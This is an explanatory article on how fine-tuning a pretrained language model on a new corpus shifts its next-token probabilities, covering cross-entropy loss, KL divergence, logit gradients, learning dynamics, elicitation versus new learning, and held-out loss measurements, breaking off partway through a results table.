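# Fine-tuning pretrained language models on a new corpus: how continued training shifts next-token probabilities

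## What fine-tuning a language model means

A language model is a program that takes the start of a passage and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Fine-tuning means training a model that already does this well for general text on a chosen body of text, the target corpus, so that continuations typical of that corpus become more probable. A company might fine-tune a general model on its drilling reports so that it learns their vocabulary. The step that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot is also largely fine-tuning, on examples of questions and good answers.

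### Tokens, context and sampling

A language model's input and output are sequences of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Common words usually take one token, while rare names and technical terms take several. Developers fix the list of possible tokens, often around a hundred thousand, before training, and fine-tuning normally doesn't change it.

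The tokens that precede a given point are its context. For each context an autoregressive model (one that predicts text from left to right) computes a raw score, or logit, for every token on the list. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. After "The ferry leaves at", a decent English model puts much of the probability on "noon", "dawn" and various numerals. Even "giraffe" has a tiny probability, because the exponential is never zero.

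Generating text means drawing one token at random from this distribution, appending it to the context, and running the model again on the longer context. Each token affects the probabilities of those that follow, so a modest shift in the probability of one early token, such as one that starts a sentence in the style of a forum post, can change the rest of the paragraph.

A model's output also depends on how tokens are sampled from its distribution. Temperature divides the logits before the exponential, and values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling discards the least likely tokens. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, set the temperature to 1 and switched nucleus sampling off so that the samples followed the model's distribution. Many evaluations do neither, and some take the most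 probable token every time. A comparison of outputs before and after fine-tuning has to use the same settings for both, or it will mix the effects of fine-tuning with those of sampling.

### Pretraining, loss and perplexity

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, typically billions of them, that start out random. Pretraining adjusts them on an enormous and varied collection of text. At every position the training program looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and takes the negative logarithm. The average over all $T$ positions is the cross-entropy loss:

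$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The text needs no human labels, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text. The loss $L$ is measured in nats per token when it is computed with natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^L$. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

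Here is one short sentence with an invented probability for each token, before and after an imagined fine-tuning run on ferry timetables and harbour notices.

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| ferry | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| leaves | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| at | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
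| noon | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| **Average loss** | | **3.07** | | **2.03** |
| **Perplexity** | | **21.5** | | **7.6** |

Most of the improvement comes from "ferry", which is unexpected in general English but an ordinary subject in a harbour notice. The probability of "noon" has not changed, because training on timetables makes it more likely that a ferry leaves at a stated time but doesn't favour any particular time. Similarly, in real corpora, training can remove the part of the loss that comes from unfamiliarity, but not the part that comes from unpredictability in the text itself.

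*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole corpus by adding up the losses of all tokens in all texts, dividing by the total number of tokens, and exponentiating the result. Long texts therefore count for more than short ones.

Training lowers the loss by small steps. After each batch of text, the program computes the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

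$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla J(\theta_k)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the loss on the training text, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Practical optimizers refine this rule but keep the same basic idea. Lowering the loss also brings the model's distribution closer, in KL divergence, to the distribution of the text.

### Resuming the same optimization on different text

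Fine-tuning is the same procedure, except that the weights start at their pretrained values and $J$ measures loss on the target corpus. Each step lowers the loss on the current batch, but nothing in the update rule preserves what the model learned from earlier text, so the model can forget older abilities if these steps disturb them.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. It needs enough memory to hold the gradient and the optimizer's running statistics for each weight, and it produces a complete new copy of the model.

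LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition to it, $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ sets the scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank $r$ of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory and tends to reduce forgetting, though it doesn't prevent it.

### One loss, several kinds of training

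Training that follows pretraining has several overlapping names. Continued pretraining usually means taking a finished model, often one that another organization built, and training it on a large amount of raw text from one domain. For example, the software company Cursor made its coding model Composer 2 by continuing to train Kimi-K2.5 on mostly code (Wolfe, 2026, *Notes on Midtraining*). Midtraining more often means a stage that the original developers plan between pretraining and the final tuning, in which they shift the training data toward better or more specialized text. The term "midtraining" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, according to *OctoThinker* (2025).

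Continued pretraining and midtraining both use next-token training. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) treat continued pretraining as the limiting case of midtraining, with no general text in the mix. In practice, many people include some general text and still call this continued pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of prompts and responses. The formula for the loss stays the same, but the training program normally counts only the response tokens. The model still uses the prompt as context, so it learns to predict the response given the prompt but isn't directly trained to predict the prompt itself. A raw corpus has no such division, so every token counts toward the loss.

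Leaving the prompt out of the loss is a convention, and it may not be the best choice. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposed including the instructions in the loss as well. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on the prompt and the response, across five base models and three datasets. Averaged over five benchmarks, the usual scheme was not the best in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and weighting both parts equally was best in one. The best weighting beat the usual one by about 6.5 percent on average. However, they picked that weighting from 35 candidates using the same benchmark scores, so fixing the weights in advance would probably give a smaller gain.

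Training shifts the probabilities of formatting as well as words. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ran a small midtraining test on chat data with special tokens that mark the start and end of each turn. The resulting model kept emitting those tokens and scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The score was 49.43 when they left out the chat formatting and 46.02 when they marked the turns with ordinary text. Most of the drop to 0 came from answers that the scoring program could no longer parse.

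### From two stages to many

Two systems from 2018 established the pattern of pretraining a model first and adapting it afterwards. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder's ULMFiT pretrained a language model on Wikipedia articles, continued training it on text from the target task, and then trained a classifier on top. OpenAI's GPT-1, with 117 million weights, had no such middle step and followed general pretraining with supervised training on each task. It used the transformer, the architecture behind most language models since. ULMFiT's middle step is the closer precursor to fine-tuning on a raw corpus. In 2020 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues studied that step, which they called domain-adaptive pretraining, and found that it improved classification in biomedicine, computer science, news and product reviews. Their model filled in missing words, but the practice was later applied to models that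 predict the next word.

Current open models go through more stages. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the data and intermediate models from every stage. They pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. They then midtrained it on 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent as many. Roughly a fifth of that text was synthetic mathematics, another fifth code, and a little over a fifth high-quality web text. The rest included worked reasoning, instructions with responses, and question-and-answer sets that other language models had rewritten from Wikipedia passages and Reddit threads. A third stage, on 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on model size, extended the model's context window from 8,192 tokens to 65,536.

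The short middle stage shows that a small amount of well-chosen text can make a model much better at what that text covers. For the version with 7 billion weights, the average score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on mathematics benchmarks and from 19.8 to 31.9 on code, while answers to general questions improved by less than three points. Some of the mathematics gain came from text made to resemble the tests. The developers generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 in the training half of one benchmark. They also filtered out copies of the benchmark questions, so leaked answers probably don't explain the gain.

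Supervised fine-tuning came next. For the version that reasons at length before answering, it used about 2.3 million prompts with responses. Preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse responses) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct or well-judged answers) came last.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is a language model before supervised fine-tuning. It continues the text it is given, so it may answer a question, or it may produce more questions if the context looks like an exam paper. An instruction-tuned model has been through the later training stages and answers the question. Those stages also shift its next-token probabilities away from the way people write.

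Kang and colleagues tested seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. For each model, they compared the perplexity of what people wrote next in Reddit threads, chatbot logs and task-oriented dialogues with the perplexity of what the model generated at the same point. The base models assigned about the same perplexity to both. The instruction-tuned models assigned very low perplexity to their own output and much higher perplexity to the human text.

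Sui ran a similar comparison on professional short fiction with 28 models and found that even base models had a higher loss on the human sentence than on their own. The loss on the human sentence was typically two to four times as high, depending on the model. Part of this gap comes from the method, since each model scores text drawn from its own distribution, but the gap was again wider after instruction tuning. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports a consistent result, with perplexity more than 4 points higher for the chat version of Llama 7B than for its base model.

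An instruction-tuned model starts further from most human-written corpora than its base model does, and training it on raw text can damage the behaviour that made it useful. In *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA additions on about 17,000 Portuguese drilling reports, then tested question answering on similar reports. When they trained the instruction-tuned model directly and applied the addition at full strength, the resulting model scored below the untouched one at every checkpoint in both model families. Training the base model and then adding the learned change to the instruction-tuned model did better throughout. This transfer is possible because the two versions share an architecture and have very similar weights.

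Applying the full transferred change left Qwen2.5-7B's score roughly the same and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's, while applying 30 to 40 percent of it improved both. These scores come from a single dataset and measure how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer, not whether the answer is correct.

*Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model, found by contrast that an instruction-tuned model was an acceptable starting point for continued pretraining, and sometimes better than a base model. The two findings are compatible because the Intern-S1 developers evaluated their models after further supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could restore abilities lost during training on raw text. Guerra and colleagues tested theirs without that further training. A base model is the natural starting point for someone who wants a model that writes like the corpus. Someone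 who wants an assistant that has absorbed the corpus can train a base model and transfer the resulting change to the assistant, or train the assistant directly and plan on another round of instruction tuning afterwards.

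## Why training on a corpus moves next-token probabilities toward it

Next-token training on a corpus moves any model's probabilities toward those of the corpus because doing so lowers the cross-entropy loss. It is harder to work out what happens in contexts that the corpus doesn't contain, and whether the model has learned something new or only changed how likely it is to produce text it could already produce.

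### The loss as entropy plus a distance

Think of the corpus as a sample from a source that, in each context $x$, produces token $i$ next with probability $c_i$. For a common context in a large archive, $c_i$ is roughly the share of occurrences in which token $i$ came next. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for the same token. Averaged over the contexts that the source produces, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[-\sum_i c_i \log p_i\right]$$

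Adding and subtracting $\sum_i c_i \log c_i$ inside the brackets splits this into two parts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\left[-\sum_i c_i \log c_i\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_i c_i \log \frac{c_i}{p_i}\right]$$

The left-hand part is the corpus's own entropy, the uncertainty about the next token that even a perfect predictor would face. The right-hand part is the KL divergence from the corpus to the model. It can't be negative, because $\log u \le u - 1$ for every positive number $u$. Summing over the tokens that the corpus uses in a given context,

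$$-\sum_i c_i \log \frac{c_i}{p_i} = \sum_i c_i \log \frac{p_i}{c_i} \le \sum_i c_i\left(\frac{p_i}{c_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i p_i - 1 \le 0$$

The expected loss equals the entropy of the corpus only when $p_i = c_i$ for every token. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes this entropy as strictly a property of the data, not the model. Training changes $p$ but not $c$, so any fall in expected loss is an equal fall in the model's divergence from the corpus. The result also holds for whole documents, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities and the divergences add up.

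The share of a loss that is entropy can't be determined from a single loss figure. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can separate the entropy from the rest of the loss for a given word without asking people what they would have expected there. Another approach is to measure how the loss changes with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), the loss on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems fell with model size along a power law toward a constant, which serves as an estimate of the entropy. Comparing two models on the same text requires no such estimate, because the entropy cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. If the average losses in the ferry example held over a large sample of harbour notices, the KL divergence would have fallen by 1.04 nats per token, whatever the entropy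 of the notices.

The average in these formulas weights each context by how often it appears in the corpus, so the loss can fall while the fit in some rare contexts gets worse. Because of the direction of the divergence, a token that the corpus uses and the model almost rules out adds a very large term to the sum. A token that the corpus never uses adds nothing directly, and loses probability only because the total must stay at 1. Training therefore pushes a model to cover everything in the corpus, including boilerplate and typing errors, and only indirectly lowers the probability of what the corpus lacks.

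The same algebra applies to supervised fine-tuning. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write its objective as the KL divergence from the distribution of demonstrated responses to the model's response distribution. If the developer mixes in older text, $c$ becomes the blend of the two sources.

### The gradient on the logits

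The decomposition shows where lower loss leads, and the gradient shows how a training step gets there. For one context, the loss is $\ell = -\sum_i c_i \log p_i$. The log probability of a token is its logit minus a normalizing term, $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the $c_i$ sum to 1, so

$$\ell = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_i c_i z_i$$

Differentiating with respect to the logit of token $k$ gives

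$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} - c_k = p_k - c_k$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability under the model minus its probability in the corpus. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, so it raises the logits of tokens that the model gives too little probability relative to the corpus and lowers the logits of those it gives too much, in proportion to the gap.

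Suppose only three tokens can follow "The minister". The base model gives "said" 0.20, "was" 0.50 and "is" 0.30, while their shares in a news corpus are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The gradient with respect to the three logits is −0.40, 0.20 and 0.20. A step of size 1 adds 0.40 to the logit of "said" and subtracts 0.20 from each of the others. Repeating the calculation from the new probabilities gives the later rows of this table.

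| | said | was | is | KL divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.396 | 1.294 |
| After 1 step | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.188 | 1.086 |
| After 2 steps | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.085 | 0.983 |
| After 3 steps | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.040 | 0.938 |
| After 4 steps | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.021 | 0.919 |
| News corpus | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.898 |

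The expected loss always exceeds the divergence by 0.898 nats, the entropy of the corpus in this context, so both fall by the same amount at every step. The divergence roughly halves with each step. The steps also get smaller because their size depends on the difference between the model's probabilities and the corpus's, which is shrinking.

In real training text, each occurrence of "The minister" has one next token, which the training program treats as having probability 1. If that token is "is", a step of size 1 raises the probability of "is" from 0.30 to 0.56 and increases the divergence from the corpus from 0.396 to 0.665. Only the average over many occurrences, of which 60 percent continue with "said", equals the gradient in the example. Large batches and small steps are useful partly because they let the variation between occurrences average out before the weights have moved far.

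The example also adjusts the logits directly, whereas real training changes the weights, which in turn changes the logits. The last layer of a model turns an internal list of perhaps 4,000 numbers, the hidden state, into logits for perhaps 100,000 tokens. During training, the gradient passes back through that layer to reach the rest of the model. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, explains that the gradient that gets through can have no more independent directions than there are numbers in the hidden state. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, found that more than 95 percent of the gradient's size is lost there. The loss may be less serious than it sounds, because no change in the hidden state could have produced the lost directions, and the last layer's own weights still receive the whole gradient. But the limit on directions means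 that a real step can't move all 100,000 logits independently, the way the example moved the three in the table.

### How one step changes other contexts

Training also changes predictions for contexts outside the corpus, even though the expected loss doesn't include them, because the model processes every context with the same weights. A weight change that makes "said" more likely after "The minister" also alters the calculation after "The chancellor", even if the word "chancellor" never appears in the training text.

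Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this effect one training step at a time. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the work, gives the full derivation. Take a context $x_u$ on which the model trains and another context $x_o$ that somebody observes. The change in the log probabilities at $x_o$ after one step is

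$$\Delta \log p(x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u)$$

$G$, the gradient on the logits from the previous section, is the model's probabilities at $x_u$ minus the target. It sets the direction and strength of the push. If the model already predicts the training text perfectly, $G$ is zero and the model's predictions don't change in any context.

$K$ determines how a training step on $x_u$ changes the logits at $x_o$. Let $Z_u$ be the matrix of derivatives of each logit at $x_u$ with respect to each weight, and let $Z_o$ be the same matrix for $x_o$. By the chain rule, the training step changes the weights by $-\eta Z_u^\top G$. This changes the logits at $x_o$ by $-\eta Z_o Z_u^\top G$, so $K = Z_o Z_u^\top$. Its entries are large when the logits at the two contexts depend on the same weights in the same way, and near zero when they depend on different weights. This matrix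 is called the empirical neural tangent kernel, and in effect it measures how similar the two contexts are for this model.

$A$ turns changes in logits into changes in log probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so $A$ subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities at $x_o$, from each logit's change. Raising only one token's logit therefore lowers the other tokens' log probabilities.

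For example, suppose the base model gives "said" 0.10, "was" 0.60 and "is" 0.30 after "The chancellor". Suppose also that, under $K$, a push on a token's logit after "The minister" moves the same token's logit after "The chancellor" by half as much and affects no other logit there. The step from the table then changes the logits after "The chancellor" by 0.20, −0.10 and −0.10. The average of these changes, weighted by the base probabilities, is −0.07, so the log probability of "said" rises by about 0.27. Its probability becomes 0.13, while "was" falls to 0.58 and "is" to 0.29.

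The formula is a first-order approximation. It leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, so it holds for small steps and for models whose gradients stay bounded, which developers usually ensure by clipping large gradients. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the optimizers developers normally use rescale the step for each weight, which would change $K$ but not the general result. For text, Ren assumes that the model always predicts from the actual preceding tokens rather than its own earlier guesses, as it does when training on a raw corpus. The change at each observed position is then a sum of terms given by the formula, one for every position in the training text.

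Applying the formula over a whole run also requires assuming that $K$ stays relatively stable. A context's influence on others may grow or shrink, but the ranking of which contexts it affects most should stay about the same. This is weaker than the assumption, common in theoretical work, that $K$ hardly changes at all. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), who build on the framework in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider the weaker assumption supported for full fine-tuning of base models over limited runs. It is less certain for LoRA and very long continued pretraining.

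### Checking the formula

Ren's simplest check uses a classifier for handwritten digits. After one deliberately large training step on an image of a 4, the classifier gave the label "4" a higher probability for that image and also for an image of a 9, which looks similar. Its output for a 0 barely changed. The ranking of how strongly digits influenced each other stayed roughly the same throughout training.

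The language-model experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. Ren trained them on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses from two public datasets of human or AI preferences. For 500 of those prompts, he tracked the log probability of 14 kinds of response throughout training, including the response the model trained on, rephrasings of it, its words in random order, and responses to other prompts.

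The trained response became steadily more likely, while rephrasings became more likely at first and less likely later. The formula accounts for both phases. Early on, $G$ is large, and the rephrasings receive part of the upward push because they resemble the trained response. As the model comes to predict the trained response well, $G$ shrinks, and the rephrasings lose more from the growth of the trained response than they gain from resembling it. The scrambled sentences resemble nothing in the training text, so they received only the downward push, and their probability fell from the start. Ren also compared preferred responses from held-out data with unrelated English sentences written by ChatGPT. The unrelated sentences generally began to decline earlier, which is consistent with a weaker upward push.

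During fine-tuning, a response from one training example kept becoming more probable after a different example's prompt, where it was wrong. Its probability rose both because it resembled the correct response and because it appeared in the training data itself. Ren suggests that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model repeats a phrase from one context in another where it is false.

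These experiments support the formula's account of which responses rise, which fall, and in what order, but they don't show that it can predict the size of a change. $K$ is enormous for a language model, with an entry for every pair of tokens at every pair of positions, so Ren used rough signs of similarity, such as shared wording and meaning, to choose which responses to observe.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind measured spillover more directly in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used a language model to help write 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords. One text contained the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. In each experiment, they inserted a single text into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight examples, during either continued pretraining on Wikipedia or instruction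 tuning. Training on the vermilion text made the model more likely to give "vermilion" as the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. The effect was much weaker, but still present, for prompts about countries or jobs.

Spillover depended on how surprising the keyword had been. The keyword spread to other contexts when the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand in the training text, and hardly spread above that level. This pattern held for three model families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. It also held among texts that shared a keyword, whose test prompts started from identical probabilities, so it can't be an artefact of dividing by a small number. The pattern fits the role of $G$, which stays large for longer when the model initially gives the right token almost no probability. However, the experiment repeated one strange text in every batch for 20 batches or more,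 which few corpora do, so it probably overstates how much spillover a single document causes in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why the model ends short of the corpus

If training reduced the KL divergence to zero, the model's probabilities would equal those of the corpus in every context the corpus contains. In practice some divergence remains, partly because the developer has only a sample of text and not the probabilities $c_i$. Most contexts longer than a few words occur only once in a corpus, so each has a single observed next token. A model would reach the lowest possible training loss by giving that token a probability of 1, which amounts to memorizing the text, but it would then predict new text from the same source badly. Developers therefore stop training when the loss on held-out text no longer falls.

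Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use simple cases to show what a model can and can't learn from a sample. If the answers in the training data are random choices among $k$ options, a model can memorize them all and still have a loss no better than $\log k$ on new data. Much of any corpus is partly arbitrary in the same way, such as the hour a particular ferry leaves.

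A corpus may also be too small to include every pattern in its source. If a source has 1,000 equally common patterns, it takes about 7,500 examples, on average, for each to appear at least once. Real patterns vary widely in frequency, so the rarest take much longer to appear. Rare patterns also have little effect on the average loss. Learning one that saves 1 nat on one token in a thousand lowers the loss by only 0.001 nats per token, so the pattern contributes little to the gradient, and the developer is unlikely to notice if the model doesn't learn it.

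Training also stops after a finite number of steps, and each step changes the probabilities less as the gap closes. In the table above, four steps removed about 95 percent of the divergence, but the probability of "said" was still 0.52 rather than 0.60.

The number of steps a model needs to match the corpus depends on its starting probabilities. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and one has a probability of 0.1 in the corpus but one in a million in the base model. The gap is only about 0.1, so a step of size 1 multiplies the token's probability by about 1.2. Getting near 0.1 takes more than 50 such steps. "Said" needed two steps to double because the base model already gave it a reasonable probability. A short run can therefore bring the probabilities of common choices almost all the way to their corpus values while leaving those of rare terms close to their starting values.

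Huang and colleagues split the push on the logits into a driving force from the training data and an opposing rebound force from the model's own current distribution. The rebound force is stronger when the model concentrates its probability on few continuations. They also found that a model's training history matters beyond its visible probabilities. Models trained toward a behaviour and then away from it returned to it faster the second time. The effect appeared for both refusals of harmful requests and the sentiment of the text. By the same logic, a base model may move quickly toward a corpus whose style was common in its pretraining data, even if it now rarely writes that way unprompted.

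A model of a given size may be unable to match the corpus everywhere, whatever its weights. Donoway and colleagues distinguish the loss that a run achieves from the lowest loss the model could reach, which they note is often unknown. A developer can therefore measure how far a run has moved the model toward a corpus, but usually can't tell how much further it could have moved.

### New regularities or a change of emphasis

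Fine-tuning on news articles can raise the probability of "said" after "The minister" for two reasons. The model may have learned from the articles how journalists write about ministers. Or it may already have been able to write news but, without a headline or dateline, assigned only a moderate probability to the text being a news article, and fine-tuning raised that probability.

The second reading treats a language model as a mixture of predictors, one for each kind of text:

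$$p(\text{next} \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, p_k(\text{next} \mid x)$$

Here $p_k$ is the next-token distribution for text of kind $k$, and $w_k(x)$ is the probability that the context $x$ is of that kind. By Bayes' rule, $w_k(x)$ is proportional to the kind's starting weight times the probability of $x$ under that kind. Fine-tuning could then shift the starting weights without changing any $p_k$.

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this picture to explain why a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. They assumed that a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a short biography, governs each document in the pretraining data. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. They proved that if the right concept is sufficiently distinct from the others,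 the model can identify it from enough examples in the prompt, even though a list of examples looks unlike any pretraining document. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on a small artificial dataset with this structure. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the dataset containing a mixture of concepts.

That work concerns prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Suhas Kotha and colleagues extended the idea to fine-tuning in 2023. They proposed that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit inference about its task toward the tasks in the new data. If so, an ability that seems lost may still be in the model, which now treats the prompt as a different kind of text.

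The probabilities in a single context can't show which reading is right. Suppose the base model's probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 after "The minister" come from a mixture of two predictors. The news predictor has a weight of 0.20 and gives the same probabilities as the news corpus. The predictor for other text has a weight of 0.80 and gives 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35. Raising the weight on the news predictor to 0.42 produces about 0.31, 0.45 and 0.25, which is almost exactly what one gradient step produced, without changing either predictor.

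The loss over a whole document can distinguish the two readings. If news has a starting weight of 0.20, the base model gives any news article at least 0.20 times the probability that a pure news predictor would. Moving all the weight to news therefore lowers the loss by at most $\log(1/0.20)$, or 1.6 nats, over the entire article. For an article of 500 tokens, that is about 0.003 nats per token. Even if the starting weight were one in a million, the reduction would be under 0.03 nats per token. The reduction is small because a few sentences already identify the article as news, and the starting weight no longer matters after that. A drop of 0.2 nats per token on long documents would have to come from something other than this shift in weight.

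This calculation treats the model as a literal mixture, which real models don't match exactly. They may infer the kind of text imperfectly, or combine many overlapping traits that fine-tuning can reweight separately and in every sentence. Some of the change may also be a shift in certain logits that is nearly the same in every context. The calculation still provides a usable test. If fine-tuning mainly changes the mixture's starting weights, the gain over the base model should be concentrated in the opening tokens of each document and mostly vanish once the base model has a page or two of the corpus in its context. If the model has learned new regularities, the gain should persist deep into the document.

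Another approach is to ask whether the base model could already produce the behaviour. Strictly, it could produce any text, since no token has zero probability. Li and Liu therefore use a practical standard, accessible support, which is what a model can produce within a realistic budget of samples or search. Fine-tuning counts as elicitation if it makes a behaviour within this support more frequent, whether the base model shows that behaviour in ordinary sampling or only among many attempts. The reweighting account breaks down if the training data contains something the base model gives a probability close to zero, because the factor by which training must multiply that probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Li and Liu's proposal is a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and what counts as accessible depends on the sampling budget. It does suggest an easy first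 check, which is to draw a few thousand samples from the base model before crediting fine-tuning with a new ability.

The amount of training that a change requires is also informative. Donoway and colleagues measure this with excess description length, or EDL:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{held-out}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{held-out}}$ is the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum measures how much more loss the model accumulated during training than the final model would on the same number of new examples. Suppose two runs both lower the loss in a straight line from 3.0 to 2.5 nats per token and then level off. If one takes 1,000 tokens and the other takes a million, their EDLs are about 250 and 250,000 nats. We would expect the quick run if the model only had to select among things it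 could already do. For instance, a single example that fits only one of 1,024 candidate rules removes 10 bits of uncertainty about which rule applies.

The experiments so far show a large difference of this kind. In *Bits That Count*, eliciting an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance, and sometimes took only a single example. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of trainable weights instead. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. So few weights can't hold much new knowledge, which means that most of what full fine-tuning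 added on those tasks probably drew on abilities the model already had.

These results come mainly from tasks with short, checkable answers. A raw corpus combines layout and tone, which a model picks up early, with names and facts, which take more data. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning a format produces a burst of early progress that can hide what happens to the underlying ability, and they recommend scoring only the tokens that carry the answer. Average loss on a corpus does not separate style from content. The two readings are compatible, and both probably apply to most runs, with reweighting mainly accounting for changes in style and new learning for changes in content. The distinction matters in practice because reweighting toward one kind of text may also bring in other habits that went with it in pretraining, including an unwanted persona.

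News offers an unusually clear way to distinguish learning new facts from reweighting what the base model learned from older text, because it can postdate all of that model's training data. Reweighting could not supply the name of a minister who took office afterwards. A developer could fine-tune on some articles about the appointment, hold out others, and measure the loss on the name at its first mention in each held-out article, before the model can copy it from the context. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models' loss on ordinary words in the same articles, with a long news context in front of both, would show how much of the remaining gain comes from learning to write like the source.

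## Measuring how well a model fits a corpus, before and after training

The test with held-out news articles follows a general routine. A developer sets aside part of the target corpus, measures the base model's loss on it, trains on the rest, and measures the loss again with everything else unchanged. The first measurement is useful even without training, because it roughly indicates how unfamiliar the corpus is to the model. But it can mislead badly when used to compare corpora in different languages.

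### Held-out loss before training

Chaitanya, Zhou and Gionis (2026) compared optimizers in *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?*, and their experiments also provide losses from before and after continued pretraining. They continued pretraining five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, on six new corpora: German, Chinese and Arabic Wikipedia, Python code from GitHub (CodeParrot), and two sets of mathematical web pages filtered for quality at different levels of strictness (FineMath-3 and FineMath-4). Pythia's developers had pretrained it on the Pile, a mostly English collection that includes English Wikipedia, scientific papers and code from GitHub.

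For each corpus, they reserved the first million tokens and computed the loss on 128 fixed windows of that text. They then did three training runs with different random seeds, each on about 100 million tokens from the rest of the corpus. The table gives the loss before training, in nats per token, and, in brackets, the average change after training with the Muon optimizer.

| Corpus | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
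|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Wikipedia | 4.530 (−1.247) | 4.009 (−1.050) | 3.699 (−1.019) | 3.171 (−0.719) | 2.626 (−0.445) |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 3.715 (−0.970) | 3.465 (−0.994) | 3.329 (−1.118) | 3.090 (−1.035) | 2.570 (−0.691) |
| FineMath-4 | 3.572 (−0.486) | 3.278 (−0.502) | 3.088 (−0.537) | 2.753 (−0.481) | 2.421 (−0.375) |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 2.936 (−0.930) | 2.761 (−0.906) | 2.747 (−1.045) | 2.620 (−1.012) | 2.150 (−0.698) |
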